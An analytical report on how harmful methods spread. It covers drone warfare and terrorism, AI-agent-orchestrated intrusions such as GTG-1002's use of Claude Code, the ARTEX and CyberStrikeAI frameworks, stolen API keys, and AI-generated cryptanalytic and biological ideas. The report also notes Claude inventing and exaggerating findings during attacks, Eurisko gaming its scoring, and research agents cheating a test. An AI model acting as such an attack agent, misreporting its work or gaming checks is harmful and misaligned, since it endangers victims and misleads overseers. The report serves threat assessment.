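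Figures from later in 2026 are higher. CSIS's *Russian Blood and Treasure* (2026) cites estimates that drones cause over 90% of Russian casualties. *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes* (Thomas, 2026) reports that Mykhailo Fedorov, a former Ukrainian defence minister, put their share of battlefield strikes at 95%, but not every strike causes a casualty. Drones also film their own attacks, which probably makes their hits easier to count than those of artillery. It is fairly safe to conclude that drones now cause most casualties, but these figures don't establish that their share has risen from 70% to 95%.

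### The June 2025 strike on Russian air bases

In Operation Spiderweb, on 1 June 2025, Ukraine's security service attacked Russian air bases thousands of kilometres apart with small drones that it had hidden in lorries and moved close to the targets. RANE's *Drones Are Redefining Asymmetric Warfare* (2025) counts five bases attacked. Hambling writes that the drones damaged or destroyed dozens of aircraft worth billions of dollars. American officials put the number of aircraft hit lower, at about twenty.

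Ukraine already had the drones, and lorries and remote control were nothing new. The plan was new. It brought short-range weapons within reach of bombers that Russia had kept far from the front. This is close to a pure case of a new operational concept that uses existing technology. The idea still took a lot of work to carry out. President Volodymyr Zelenskyy said the operation took more than eighteen months from the start of planning, and the security service needed people who could work secretly inside Russia.

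Israel attacked targets in Iran with smuggled drones less than two weeks after Ukraine's Operation Spiderweb. It can hardly have copied Ukraine in that time, so planners in the two countries probably reached a similar idea independently. Both countries had intelligence services that could carry it out. Hambling notes that all the equipment is easy to obtain but thinks an operation like Spiderweb would be highly ambitious for a terrorist group. Re: Russia doubted that such operations would change the course of the war, although they do considerable damage.

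### AI guidance in 2026

Ordinary FPV drones depend on a radio link that an enemy can jam. Jakub Jajcay, a Slovak volunteer who served with a Ukrainian drone team, came home "a bit disillusioned" partly for this reason, according to Trench Art's *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere* (2026). A drone that can recognise its target and finish the flight by itself is much harder to stop by jamming. Kirichenko (2025) reports that AI has raised the accuracy of FPV strikes from 30–50% to around 80%.

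By mid-2026 Ukraine was using the Hornet, an autonomous attack drone that costs about $6,000 and can fly up to 150 kilometres. CSIS estimates that Russia suffered nearly eight casualties for each Ukrainian one in the first half of the year, up from two or three for much of the war. It attributes much of this to drones, including those with AI, but also cites other causes, such as Russia's reduced access to the Starlink satellite network, so the ratio does not measure AI's contribution.

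Russia has similar technology. On 2 December 2026 it struck Kyiv with autonomously guided drones, and *Ukraine Drone Brief* (Kryzhanivska, 2026) reports that some Russian designs can choose and attack targets without an operator. Zelenskyy has warned that AI could lead battlefield decisions as early as 2027, according to *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (Kakissis, 2026). For decades, engineers had wanted weapons that find their own targets. In Ukraine, AI has mainly made an existing use of drones work despite jamming.

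There is much less evidence that terrorists use AI guidance. In *AI and the New Blueprint of Terrorism*, Fishman (2026) expects them to attack with AI-guided weapons, probably drones, within the next few years. This is a reasonable forecast, but it isn't evidence of use. Fishman used to lead Facebook's work against terrorist groups and now runs a company that sells safety services to AI developers, a commercial interest he declares. He argues that terrorists can accept cruder targeting than an army would, so freely available models may be good enough for them. He also recalls wondering in 2007 why al-Qaeda was so slow to take up social media, and three years later the group was using it in earnest.

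### Why Western cities have seen so few attacks

After 2017 the Islamic State's methods spread mainly to groups already fighting wars. Rassler and Veilleux-Lepage describe 2018 to 2024 as a plateau, during which affiliates of the Islamic State and al-Qaeda in Africa used drones mostly to scout, film and direct attacks. The Houthis in Yemen, who have long-range drones, were an exception. Hamas also used small explosive drones against Israeli surveillance posts at the start of its attack on 7 October 2023.

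Several analysts had expected the threat to reach the West. Rassler wrote in 2018 that an "obvious shift" would be for the Islamic State to use armed drones against civilians there. Speckhard and Shajkovci (2019), in *Terrorists' Use of Drones Promises to Extend Beyond Caliphate Battles*, also thought terrorist drone attacks would become more common. Stratfor's more cautious forecast, *Beyond the Buzz* (February 2017), predicted attacks outside Iraq and Syria but said the group's technique would be hard to repeat in other countries.

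The cautious forecast has proved more accurate. In 2019 an American, Jason Muzzicato, used a DJI drone to drop homemade bombs on his former girlfriend's house, and Hambling is surprised that there have not been more such cases. In Europe, drones have mostly caused disruption. Sightings closed Munich airport overnight in October 2025 and stranded thousands of passengers, according to The Brussels Times' *Europe faces the drone threat*.

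Ignorance of the method cannot explain this, because the Islamic State advertised it and even published images of imagined drone attacks on American landmarks. Horowitz's adoption-capacity theory would predict that something so cheap spreads quickly. It did in war zones, but groups there had a supply of military explosives. In July 2018, Stratfor's *When Drones Attack* identified the difficulty of obtaining or making munitions as the main limit. In TorchStone Global's *Drone Threat 2025*, an analyst who had made the same judgement in 2018 found that it had held up since.

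Motive probably matters as much. An attacker who has managed to make a bomb can usually deliver it without a drone, and one who expects to die gains little from attacking at a distance. Some deadlier methods need no explosives. In July 2016 a man in Nice killed 86 people with a lorry, several times as many as officials think the Islamic State's drone bombs killed in Iraq and Syria. Sujan and Sobuj, the brothers who bought drone parts for the group, also sent more than $8,000 to Mohamed Elshinawy for an attack in the United States, but he bought no drones. He was arrested in December 2015, before the bombing campaign had shown what drones could do, so his case is only weak evidence that attackers prefer other methods.

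Policing has helped, although it is hard to say how much. Police broke up the brothers' network with arrests in several countries in 2015 and 2017. They are more likely to notice someone trying to obtain explosives than someone buying a camera drone. Countermeasures such as jammers and nets have helped less. Rassler points out that they protect only the places where they are installed, and most of a city has none.

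Attackers may also need to see a method succeed in circumstances like their own before they copy it. Many criminals seem to have taken up ransomware only after CryptoLocker made money, and no terrorist has yet had a comparable success with a drone in a Western city. If this partly explains the lag, a single deadly attack could lead to others fairly quickly.

The past few years may therefore be a poor guide to the next few. The TorchStone analyst reopened the question in 2025 because the war in Ukraine had changed drones so much, and Rassler and Veilleux-Lepage expect the war to lead to a new burst of terrorist drone use. Better and cheaper drones would not make explosives easier to obtain, but they would let an attacker do more with a small amount. Terrorist attacks of any kind are also rare in Western countries, so a few years without a major drone attack are weak evidence of how likely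 one is.

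## Computer break-ins run by AI agents, 2025 and 2026

Hackers who take up AI agents face fewer physical obstacles than terrorists who take up drones. They need no explosives, they can work from another country, and they lose little when an attempt fails. Breaking into computers was also an established business long before language models. A state-backed group ran a spying campaign largely through an AI agent in September 2025, and about a year later criminals were using similar methods in many countries. It is less clear whether those criminals had been waiting for a better way to organise the work or for better models.

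### The espionage campaign of September 2025

Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, detected the campaign in mid-September 2025 and made it public two months later. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025) attributes it to a Chinese state-sponsored group that the company labels GTG-1002. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful break-ins and spent ten days closing the accounts it could identify.

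GTG-1002 used Claude Code, an agent that Anthropic sells to programmers. The group built a framework around it that split each operation into small technical jobs and gave them to several copies of the model at once. The framework kept a record of what each copy had found and used it to assign the next job, so an operation could stop and resume days later, or pass to another team. People chose the targets and then stepped in at only a few points, such as when the operation was ready to exploit the weaknesses it had found, or when someone had to decide which data to take. In one example, Claude worked on a stage for one to four hours and the operator for two to ten minutes.

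Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work by itself. The company inferred this from the number, speed and pattern of the requests, which peaked at several a second. The figure therefore describes Claude's share of the activity. It is a poor guide to how much Claude contributed to the success, because a person's quick decision about which target to choose may matter more than a thousand requests.

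GTG-1002 relied mostly on free programs that professional security testers use, and most of the software it wrote connected those programs to Claude. In June 2025 Anthropic had found another attacker using Claude during break-ins, but people directed that operation throughout. GTG-1002's operation was new in that the model did the routine work while people supervised it. Like the deck crews on USS Langley, the group gained mainly by arranging familiar steps differently. Anthropic attributes the result to "orchestration of commodity resources rather than technical innovation".

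Claude also often exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented them. It reported passwords that did not work and presented public information as an important discovery. The operators had to check its results carefully, which slowed them down. Anthropic considers these errors an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

All of this evidence comes from Anthropic, whose product the attackers used. The company could see only what the attackers did with Claude, and its report includes no server addresses or software samples that outside investigators could check. The report also doesn't compare the campaign with what similar groups achieve without AI, so it is hard to judge whether a handful of successes in about 30 attempts was a good result for the attackers.

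For some months the case looked exceptional. That November, Google (2025) described hostile groups as experimenting with AI in their operations. In the spring of 2026, CSIS's *Beyond Autonomous Attacks* still called autonomous attacks "largely aspirational". Its more typical example was the breach of nine Mexican government agencies, in which one capable person directed every stage, using Claude Code and ChatGPT. Data on 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned also suggest that most attackers used AI as an assistant. According to the law firm Mishcon de Reya, 67.3% of the accounts had used it to write malicious software, but only 6.5% had used it for help moving around inside a network after breaking in.

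### ARTEX

This changed in the late summer of 2026 with ARTEX, an agentic framework for penetration testing. In penetration testing, organisations have someone attack their systems to find weaknesses. The user states a goal in ordinary language, and ARTEX divides the work among specialised agents. It has no AI model of its own, so the user connects one from a company such as Anthropic, OpenAI or DeepSeek.

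The FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026), a notice dated 13 November, reports that a developer with the username Autumn-27 released ARTEX in July on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. Greig (2026), in *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’*, gives the month as August. The FBI dates malicious use from at least August, so by either account attackers began using ARTEX within two months of its release, and perhaps within days.

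The developer said that ARTEX was for authorised testing only and withdrew it from GitHub on 8 October, too late to stop it spreading. Cox (2026), in *‘The Code Is Already Copied Everywhere’*, reports that several people were still offering copies in late November, and the FBI also mentions a commercial version. By early November researchers had found more than 1,600 ARTEX consoles (the web pages used to control it) exposed to the public internet. This figure counts installations, not attacks, and some may belong to legitimate testers. The FBI thinks the true number is much higher because firewalls would hide many installations.

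Hackers using ARTEX took personal information about roughly 67,000 people from South Korean financial institutions. Another attack, on a backup service run by the software company ConnectWise, gave the attackers a way into the systems of more than 2,250 customers. In some cases the attackers gained privileged access less than three hours after choosing a target.

Attackers used Chinese models for most of the work in the installations that investigators have analysed. DeepSeek's Flash models were the most common. The FBI attributes their popularity to their mix of ability and low cost and their lack of visible safeguards against this kind of work. Some attackers did not pay for their models. Greig reports that Amazon found groups stealing the digital keys that give customers access to AI services, then using that access to search for more keys.

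The FBI also says ARTEX lets people with minimal technical expertise carry out complex attacks. This may be true, but the notice gives little information about how skilled the attackers were, and Microsoft blames the ConnectWise attack on hackers backed by the Chinese state. CSIS cites a forecast by the security company CrowdStrike that moderately resourced groups would gain most from AI. Such groups know enough to notice a model's mistakes, which GTG-1002's operators evidently had to do often.

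### Whether the tools gave attackers a new capability

Before ARTEX appeared, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had forecast that AI tools would enable a wider range of groups to break into computers. In June 2026 the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, warned that AI could transform hacking within months.

The rise in attacks took longer to appear. On 22 September 2026, Martin wrote in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that software companies were fixing flaws at record rates but nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks. Two months later, the NCSC said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, according to Martin's *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (2026). The increase had probably just begun when the first article appeared.

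In its November statement, the NCSC says that the tools AI agents use offer "no new capability" to a typical attacker and that none of the weaknesses they exploit are new. Anyone could already obtain the individual hacking programs. But the NCSC also credits ARTEX and similar frameworks with "an uplift in capability", which comes from having an agent run those programs. The frameworks mostly supply the competent direction that the older programs needed. An agent works faster than a person, searches more thoroughly, learns from its failures at once and costs little.

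AI can put new victims at risk just by making existing kinds of attack easier. Richard Horne, the head of the NCSC, said the danger was growing because attackers could now find long-tolerated weaknesses on a huge scale, "not because AI has invented new ways to attack us" (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). A flaw in an obscure website for suppliers posed little risk when finding it took a skilled person's time. The FBI says ARTEX is particularly good at finding such systems.

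Other countries' figures are harder to interpret. In late November Switzerland confirmed its first five attacks by AI agents, four of which succeeded, according to The Hacker News' *Switzerland Confirms AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Breached Critical Infrastructure Operators* (2026). Two of the four targeted critical infrastructure operators, though neither caused major disruption. Reporting was voluntary, and organisations that blocked an attack might not have noticed or reported it, so four out of five is probably not the usual success rate. The Swiss agency also found that the number of AI attack tools freely accessible online had nearly doubled since October, but it did not count how often anyone used them.

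### CyberStrikeAI

On 1 December 2026, Microsoft published a more detailed account of one attack. The attacker used CyberStrikeAI, another framework built for penetration testing, against an internet provider that Microsoft did not name. According to The Hacker News' *Microsoft Details AI-Assisted ISP Attack That Compromised Three Peer Servers* (2026), the attacker was reading subscribers' records about seven minutes after the first command Microsoft recovered, and had a foothold on three more servers within 13 minutes.

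Microsoft described the techniques as "largely familiar", but the attack was unusually fast and persistent. Several parts ran at the same time, and when an attempt failed, another followed with some detail changed. Decipher's *The Age of AI Framework Intrusions is Here* (2026) quotes Microsoft's warning that the timings leave out any preparation before the first recorded event, so the whole attack may have taken much longer than 13 minutes.

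The investigators traced the attack to a CyberStrikeAI console, but they could not tell which steps the AI took and which the operator took. This makes the case weaker evidence of autonomy than GTG-1002's campaign, in which Anthropic could see the requests to its model. According to ThreatRoundup's *AI-Assisted Intruders Hit an ISP’s Subscriber Data in Seven Minutes* (2026), Microsoft found similar behavior in seven other break-ins, including at a government body and a national rail operator. Microsoft did not call the attack on the internet provider fully autonomous.

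In November the same operator replaced CyberStrikeAI with a modified copy of ARTEX, so at least for this attacker, one framework could substitute for another. ThreatBook, a Chinese security company that had bought CyberStrikeAI in September, withdrew the free version at the end of November. The Hacker News' *ThreatBook Kills Open-Source Version of CyberStrikeAI* (2026) notes that GitHub users had already made more than 1,300 copies.

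### Earlier frameworks

The surge of late 2026 has two main explanations. AI models may already have been capable of these attacks, and ARTEX packaged a way of working that let many more people use them. Or the models criminals could obtain cheaply may have only just become good enough. If the first explanation is right, attacks should have increased soon after someone released a usable framework. If the second is right, earlier frameworks should have had little effect until the models improved.

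Several frameworks are older than ARTEX:

| Framework | Date | Early use |
|---|---|---|
| PentestGPT | 2023 | Researchers' tool that suggested each step for a person to carry out |
| PentAGI | 2025 | Free tool for security testers, which attackers were using by late 2026 |
| Villager | July 2025 | Free tool that worked with a DeepSeek model |
| GTG-1002's framework | By September 2025 | Private, used against about 30 organisations |
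| CyberStrikeAI | November 2025 | Free tool, linked to attacks on firewalls in early 2026 |
| ARTEX | July or August 2026 | Free tool, in wide criminal use from August |

Villager fits the first explanation least well. It combined standard testing programs with a cheap Chinese model a year before ARTEX did, and people downloaded it about 10,000 times in its first two months, but no comparable wave of attacks followed. CyberStrikeAI had also been public for about eight months when ARTEX appeared. The security company Team Cymru linked CyberStrikeAI to a campaign in January and February 2026 against firewalls in more than 50 countries. So by the summer of 2026, attackers had the idea and a choice of free tools for carrying it out.

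The first explanation could still be right if ARTEX was much better than its predecessors. CryptoLocker was the ransomware that other gangs copied, though it too was not the first of its kind. The NCSC identified ARTEX as the framework receiving most attention in November, even though CyberStrikeAI had been available for longer and had several times as many "stars", the bookmarks that GitHub users give to projects they like. ARTEX may have been easier to use or more reliable, or it may just have been in the news.

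### How far open models trail closed ones

The second explanation depends on when cheap models became good enough. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which compares closed models, available only through their developers, with open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and modify. In its tests, the best recent open models performed about as well on hacking tasks as closed models released four to seven months before them. The gap had been six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025.

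AISI used two kinds of test. The first was a set of 70 short tasks, each testing a particular skill, with five attempts at each. The second was a simulated 32-step attack on a company network of about 20 machines. It would take a human expert roughly 20 hours.

| | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Released | June 2026 | April 2026 |
| Closest closed model on short tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) |
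| Result on the simulated attack | Level with Claude Opus 4.5 | Below Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) |
| Cost of one full-length run at the simulated attack | About $46 | $1.19 |

The same run cost about $85 with either Claude Opus model, around seventy times as much as with DeepSeek V4-Pro. The results for the simulated attack are less certain than those for the short tasks because AISI has only a few such simulations, and none of them include defenders. AISI also made no special effort to improve the open models' performance, so it may have slightly underestimated them.

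These gaps give a rough date for when an open model would match the closed model that GTG-1002 was using in September 2025. A gap of four to seven months would put it between January and April 2026, and the older gap of six to ten months would put it between March and July. Attackers began using ARTEX in August at the latest. The second explanation therefore fits the dates well, if people needed a little time to learn about the new models and try them.

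The match is only approximate, however. AISI did not test DeepSeek's Flash models, which the attackers preferred, and even V4-Pro did worse on the simulated attack than a closed model from September 2025. But many real targets are easier than AISI's simulation. In the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta got into real systems during security tests, mostly by basic means such as using exposed passwords. If a modest model can break into targets like these, open models may have been capable of it well before ARTEX.

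Steady improvement in models could still have caused a sudden rise in successful attacks. AISI estimated in February 2026 that the length of hacking task the best models could complete with 80% reliability was doubling every 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. At that rate it would grow about sixfold in a year, roughly the time between Villager and ARTEX. Small gains in reliability also matter more in a long attack. If an attack has 20 steps and fails when any one of them fails, raising a model's success rate at each step from 90% to 98% raises its chance of completing the attack from 12% to 67%. Real agents can retry a failed step, so the actual figures would differ. But a framework that nearly always got stuck in 2025 could have become useful in 2026 without any change to its code.

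### Which explanation fits better

The two explanations are compatible, because an attacker needs both a framework and a good enough model. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026), a mathematical study of when to release open models, distinguishes when someone obtains a model from when they can use it effectively. If a use has several requirements that people can work on at the same time, it becomes possible when the last one is met. Free frameworks existed by mid-2025. Cheap models about as capable as what GTG-1002 had used probably arrived in the first half of 2026, so the models seem to have come later than the frameworks.

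The simultaneous rise of several frameworks also favours the second explanation, because better models would help the users of every framework, whereas the release of ARTEX directly helped only its own users. The NCSC named five frameworks besides ARTEX in its November statement. Google's *ARTEX and Friends* (2026) reports that by September the more advanced hostile groups were already starting to move from simple prompts to agents. Mishcon de Reya describes a ransomware operation called JADEPUFFER, also from the summer of 2026, which the security company Sysdig considers an early example of an attack run by an AI agent. Publicity about ARTEX could also have increased the use of other frameworks, though, by leading criminals to look for similar tools.

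An experiment from early 2024 shows that both the model and how it is used can matter. Richard Fang and colleagues at the University of Illinois gave ten models the same agentic framework and had them attack test websites with 15 known weaknesses. GPT-4, then the strongest model, exploited 11 of them within five attempts, while the eight open models exploited none. GPT-4 also did much worse without its reference documents and detailed instructions. Repeating the experiment with the cheap models of 2025 and 2026, using both ARTEX and an older framework such as Villager, would be the most direct way to find out how much the models and the frameworks each contributed to the surge.

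Open models also gave criminals more dependable access. Anthropic could close GTG-1002's accounts, but nobody can take back a downloaded model, and users can often remove its safeguards. Bitcoin had given ransomware gangs a similar advantage over e-gold. An ability is therefore less useful to a criminal in a closed model than in an open one. Criminals can partly get round this with stolen keys or illegal resellers, but the supplier can still cut off that access.

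The answer is probably different for GTG-1002 and for the criminals of 2026. GTG-1002 used a model that was on sale to anyone, and few others are known to have organised an attack in the same way at the time, so its method of working probably set it apart. The later criminals could choose from several free frameworks, and until shortly before they had more likely lacked a cheap and capable model that nobody could take away. ARTEX then saved them much of the remaining effort. This judgement is tentative because some people managed without the newest models in the CyberStrikeAI attacks of early 2026, and because the surge had lasted only about three months by the start of December.

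Events in 2027 may provide a better test. On 1 December 2026 the NCSC reported that two models had solved the hardest hacking simulation AISI had built, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026). If open models stay four to seven months behind the leading ones, they should reach that level by about the middle of 2027. AISI cautions that they may not keep pace with the latest jumps, and AISI and its American counterpart found that a newer open model, Kimi K3, still trailed the leading American models. But if open models do catch up and attackers using their existing frameworks start breaking into better-defended targets, that would be strong evidence that the models' abilities had been limiting the attackers.

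## Whether AI can supply the missing idea

The criminals who used ARTEX already knew they wanted to break into computers, and AI agents did much of the work. AI might also help at an earlier stage, by suggesting a harmful use that nobody has thought of. Someone then has to recognise that the suggestion would work, and test it. Different people can propose, recognise and test an idea, as when Cambell proposed the angled flight deck, Boddington saw its value and the British navy tested it. An AI model may be good at proposing ideas but poor at judging them, or the other way round.

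### Eurisko

In the early 1980s Douglas Lenat, a computer scientist at Stanford University, used a program called Eurisko to design fleets of spaceships for a tournament of the war game Traveller. Each player had a trillion credits to spend on up to 100 ships. Each ship had about 50 features to decide on, such as armour, engines and weapons, so there were far too many possible fleets for a computer to try them all.

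Lenat's 1983 paper *EURISKO* explains how the program narrowed the search. Lenat entered 146 concepts from the game by hand, such as types of weapon and damage, and supplied a sensible starting fleet of twenty large ships. Eurisko changed the fleet, simulated a battle between two versions, and looked for differences that might explain why one had won. It turned these differences into general rules, such as "more armour is better", and designed new fleets to test them. The first changes were random, but the rules that survived testing increasingly guided later changes.

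The fleet that Lenat entered in 1981 had 96 ships, most of them slow and heavily armoured, with many small weapons. Most of his opponents had about twenty ships, each with one enormous gun. In a typical first exchange, Eurisko's fleet lost about fifteen ships and sank only five, but it still had about 80, and the enemy had none left after a few more rounds. The fleet also included a tiny ship that hardly any weapon could hit. This idea came from a simulated battle in which a lifeboat survived round after round after the rest of its side was gone.

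Lenat won the tournament, although he had never played the game. The organisers changed the rules, and he won again in 1982 with a fleet of mostly fast, unarmoured ships. Johnson (1984), in *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own*, reports that the organisers then threatened to end the tournaments if he won a third time, so he withdrew.

Lenat contributed a lot himself. Eurisko ran overnight, and each morning he deleted the rules he thought were wrong and rewarded those he liked. He gave himself 60% of the credit and the program 40%, but said neither could have won alone. By his account, Eurisko came up with all the unusual designs and recognised the importance of most of them.

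Some people doubt that Eurisko was special. In *Replicating Douglas Lenat's Traveller TCS win with publicly-known techniques*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, contributors suggest that anyone who simulated enough battles on a computer could have won, especially against opponents who cared more about role-playing. This is plausible, since Johnson puts the number of simulated battles at about 10,000. But the game's designers had used a computer too, and they had concluded from their mathematical model that the best fleet was about twenty huge ships.

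In either case, Eurisko depended on a fast and accurate test. The simulations followed the tournament's rules, so a fleet that won overnight would probably win in the tournament. Lenat admitted that the program had mostly found loopholes. For example, a hit on a ship's crew cut its number to the next lower power of ten. Eurisko therefore put 101 people on each ship that needed 99, so that the first hit left 100, which would be useless in a real navy. Johnson describes another loophole in Eurisko's own scoring system, where one rule earned a high score by listing itself as the creator of other valuable concepts.

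### Research ideas from language models

Language models can suggest ideas in almost any field, and researchers at Stanford have tested how good those ideas are. In their first study, 49 experts and an AI agent proposed research projects about language models. According to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), the agent generated 4,000 rough ideas on each topic, removed the duplicates and ranked the rest in a tournament. Expert reviewers who did not know where the proposals came from rated the AI's ideas more novel than the experts', at 5.64 out of 10 against 4.84.

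In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) then tested the ideas by having people carry them out. They randomly assigned an idea to each of 43 researchers, who each spent about 100 hours on the experiments and wrote a short paper. New reviewers scored the results. The average overall score of the AI's ideas fell from 5.38 before the experiments to 3.41 afterwards, while the experts' average fell from 4.60 to 3.97. With so few projects, the final difference could easily be due to chance, but the larger fall in the AI's scores was statistically significant.

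Reviewers of the original proposals often assumed the method would work. Once they had results, they could see when it was no better than a simpler method, and they noticed flaws in the experiments that they had missed when reading the proposals. The AI was good at proposing ideas that sounded promising, and even experts were poor at recognising which of them would succeed.

The ideas in this study came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model much weaker than those of late 2026, and all concerned ways of prompting language models. More recent research still finds that AI-generated ideas tend to stay close to the papers they start from. *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration* (2026) measures how far new ideas are from the papers that inspired them. The average distance was 0.322 for AI-generated ideas and 0.410 for later human papers citing the same work, and the AI-generated ideas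 were closer in all twelve scientific fields.

*Can Frontier Auto Researchers Reconstruct Human Research Decisions in AI?* (2026) compares AI systems' ideas with the choices human researchers made in published papers. Even the AI's best idea for each paper matched only 12% of the checklist items about the method, compared with 42% of those about the problem. A different method may be just as good, so these scores don't directly measure quality. But the models were better at identifying a promising problem than at arriving at the method people used, which matters for misuse because an operational concept has to include a workable method.

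Models can learn to recognise good ideas, given enough past results. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) gave models pairs of ideas from AI papers and asked which had worked better. Ordinary models did no better than guessing. A version of GPT-4.1 trained on 6,000 earlier pairs and given a search tool chose correctly 77% of the time. On 45 harder pairs it scored 64.4%, while groups of five experts voting scored 48.9%. That is only 29 correct answers against 22, so the size of the advantage is uncertain. A model would have much less to learn from in a field such as biological terrorism, where there have been few attempts and even fewer reliable accounts of why they failed.

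### Mathematics and cryptography in 2026

By 2026 AI models were finding correct ideas that experts had missed. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) lists several mathematical results from the few months up to late July. Google researchers used Gemini to solve several problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, and OpenAI researchers used GPT to settle another, the unit distance conjecture. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 settled the Jacobian conjecture. The cryptographer Matthew Green points out in *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) that many such results are easy to check. Some come with a proof that a computer can verify, and the Jacobian result is a counterexample that anyone can confirm by calculation.

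Anthropic's work on cryptography was closer to a dangerous use. Its researchers asked another model, Claude Mythos Preview, to look for weaknesses in HAWK, a proposed method of signing digital messages meant to resist quantum computers. HAWK had survived two years of expert review. Earlier research had proved that a certain kind of hidden symmetry in its mathematics would allow an attack, but nobody knew whether an attacker could find one. Claude found one and turned it into a working attack in about 60 hours, for roughly $100,000. For the smallest version of HAWK, the attack reduced the expected work of finding the secret key from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, about 67 million times fewer. Larger versions were still impractical to break, and HAWK was not yet in use.

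Several copies of Claude worked on the problem together. One wrongly dismissed the winning idea as infeasible, but another pursued it. The finished attack could run against a weakened version of HAWK in a few hours, so the researchers could easily confirm that it worked.

The same model also improved an attack on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. The new attack is 200 to 800 times faster than the best earlier one but still far too slow to run. Claude found it in about a week. Two researchers then needed nearly a month to convince themselves it was correct, because they couldn't run the attack and had to check the reasoning instead.

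Claude first reported that there was nothing easy to find in AES. The researcher's replies contained no technical hints and mainly told it to keep the same target and look for something new. The researcher therefore supplied the goal and the persistence, and Claude supplied the method. Many attackers would need the same kind of help, because they already know what they want to achieve. Help with the method would be less useful for something like leak extortion in ransomware, where the hard part was noticing that an existing ability could make money.

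Green thinks the HAWK attack was a more thorough application of tools that experts already had, with no fundamentally new mathematics. This is not very reassuring about misuse, because the deck park on USS Langley and Operation Spiderweb also combined familiar things in a new way.

### An unfamiliar biological threat

There is much less evidence about ideas in biology. The best-known experiment, by the biologist Kevin Esvelt, is reported in *Foundation models may exhibit staged progression in novel CBRN threat disclosure* (2025; CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear). Esvelt used a forthcoming report, which he had co-written, about a biological threat that few people had considered. Because the report was still unpublished, neither the models nor the participants could have read its conclusions.

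Esvelt asked twelve people with graduate training in biology to predict the consequences of the development the report described. Ten could use Claude 3.5 Sonnet as well as the web, and two could use only the web. After an hour, those with the model averaged 28.5 out of 100, and the other two averaged 43.5. An old magazine article on the subject scored 36. The groups were too small to establish that the model made people's predictions worse, but it did not help them foresee the danger. Most of those who used it accepted its first answers, which were wrong but confidently worded.

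Esvelt then questioned the same model himself, trying not to give anything away, and its summary scored 80. A smaller model scored 5. He suggests that models can at first reason about a new threat only when someone who knows about it asks the questions. Later models might help experts who don't know about it, and eventually people with no training. If so, testing models on threats that only a few trusted scientists know about could give some warning.

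The gap between 28.5 and 80 has more than one possible explanation. Esvelt admits that he may have given the model hints by accident, and he knew which lines of questioning to avoid. But he also kept asking it for examples and telling it to reconsider, whether or not its answers were right. Other people could learn to do this, and Anthropic's researcher did something similar by pushing Claude to keep working on AES.

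The experiment also made the task easier in one respect by telling everyone which development to think about. It tested whether people could recognise a danger, not whether they would have thought of it. Experts found even this hard. All 43 people who wrote the report and a related article had doubted the threat at first, and many changed their minds only after a long investigation. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was two years old by late 2026, so its failure is weak evidence of what the newest models could do.

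### Fast tests in software and slow ones in biology

An AI system can make up for poor judgement by trying many ideas, if the tests are quick and cheap. *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (Si, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes software that turned a model's research ideas into code, ran the experiments and gave the model the results. The model then combined the successful ideas or tried something different.

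| Task | Starting point | Best AI result | Best human result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train a small model to solve maths problems | 48.0% correct | 69.4% correct | 68.8% correct |
| Train a small language model to a set standard | 35.9 minutes | 19.7 minutes | 2.1 minutes |

The human result in the first row is the best from a Stanford class, and the one in the second is from a public competition. Two of the three AI models stopped improving early. While the team was developing the system, models also cheated several times by letting the small model see the words it was supposed to predict, exploiting a flaw in the test as Eurisko did.

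In the second task, each AI model tried 800 ideas in ten rounds, and each training run during the search was limited to 25 minutes. Biological experiments often take days or weeks because living things need time to grow. If a group could run only one week-long test at a time, 800 tests would take more than fifteen years. A large laboratory could run many at once, but a small group working in secret would find this difficult.

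Biological results can also be hard to interpret. Members of Aum Shinrikyo, for example, never agreed on why their spraying had failed. An accident could injure the people doing the work or alert the police, and a group cannot rehearse a weapon's effect on a whole population. A hacker can often practise on a private copy of the target's software and learn within seconds whether an attack works. AI is therefore likely to produce workable new ideas for computer attacks sooner than for biological ones. Some digital ideas are also slow to check, as the AES result shows, but a criminal can concentrate on those a computer can test.

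### What developers conclude about their models

OpenAI's strongest judgement concerns computer security. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports that OpenAI said on 1 September that its Astra model had reached the field's "critical" threshold. The company planned to release the model broadly but to limit its most powerful hacking abilities to trusted testers at first. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's safety framework, a model can reach this threshold either by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, or by devising and carrying out new attack strategies when given only a broad goal. Since either is enough, the announcement does not establish that Astra can invent a new kind of attack.

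Anthropic has been less definite about other weapons. Zhang notes that in February 2026 it could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help "moderately-resourced state programs" develop weapons of mass destruction. This means Anthropic's tests could no longer provide reassurance, not that Anthropic found the model could give such help. Helping a state with a known type of weapon is also different from thinking of a new one.

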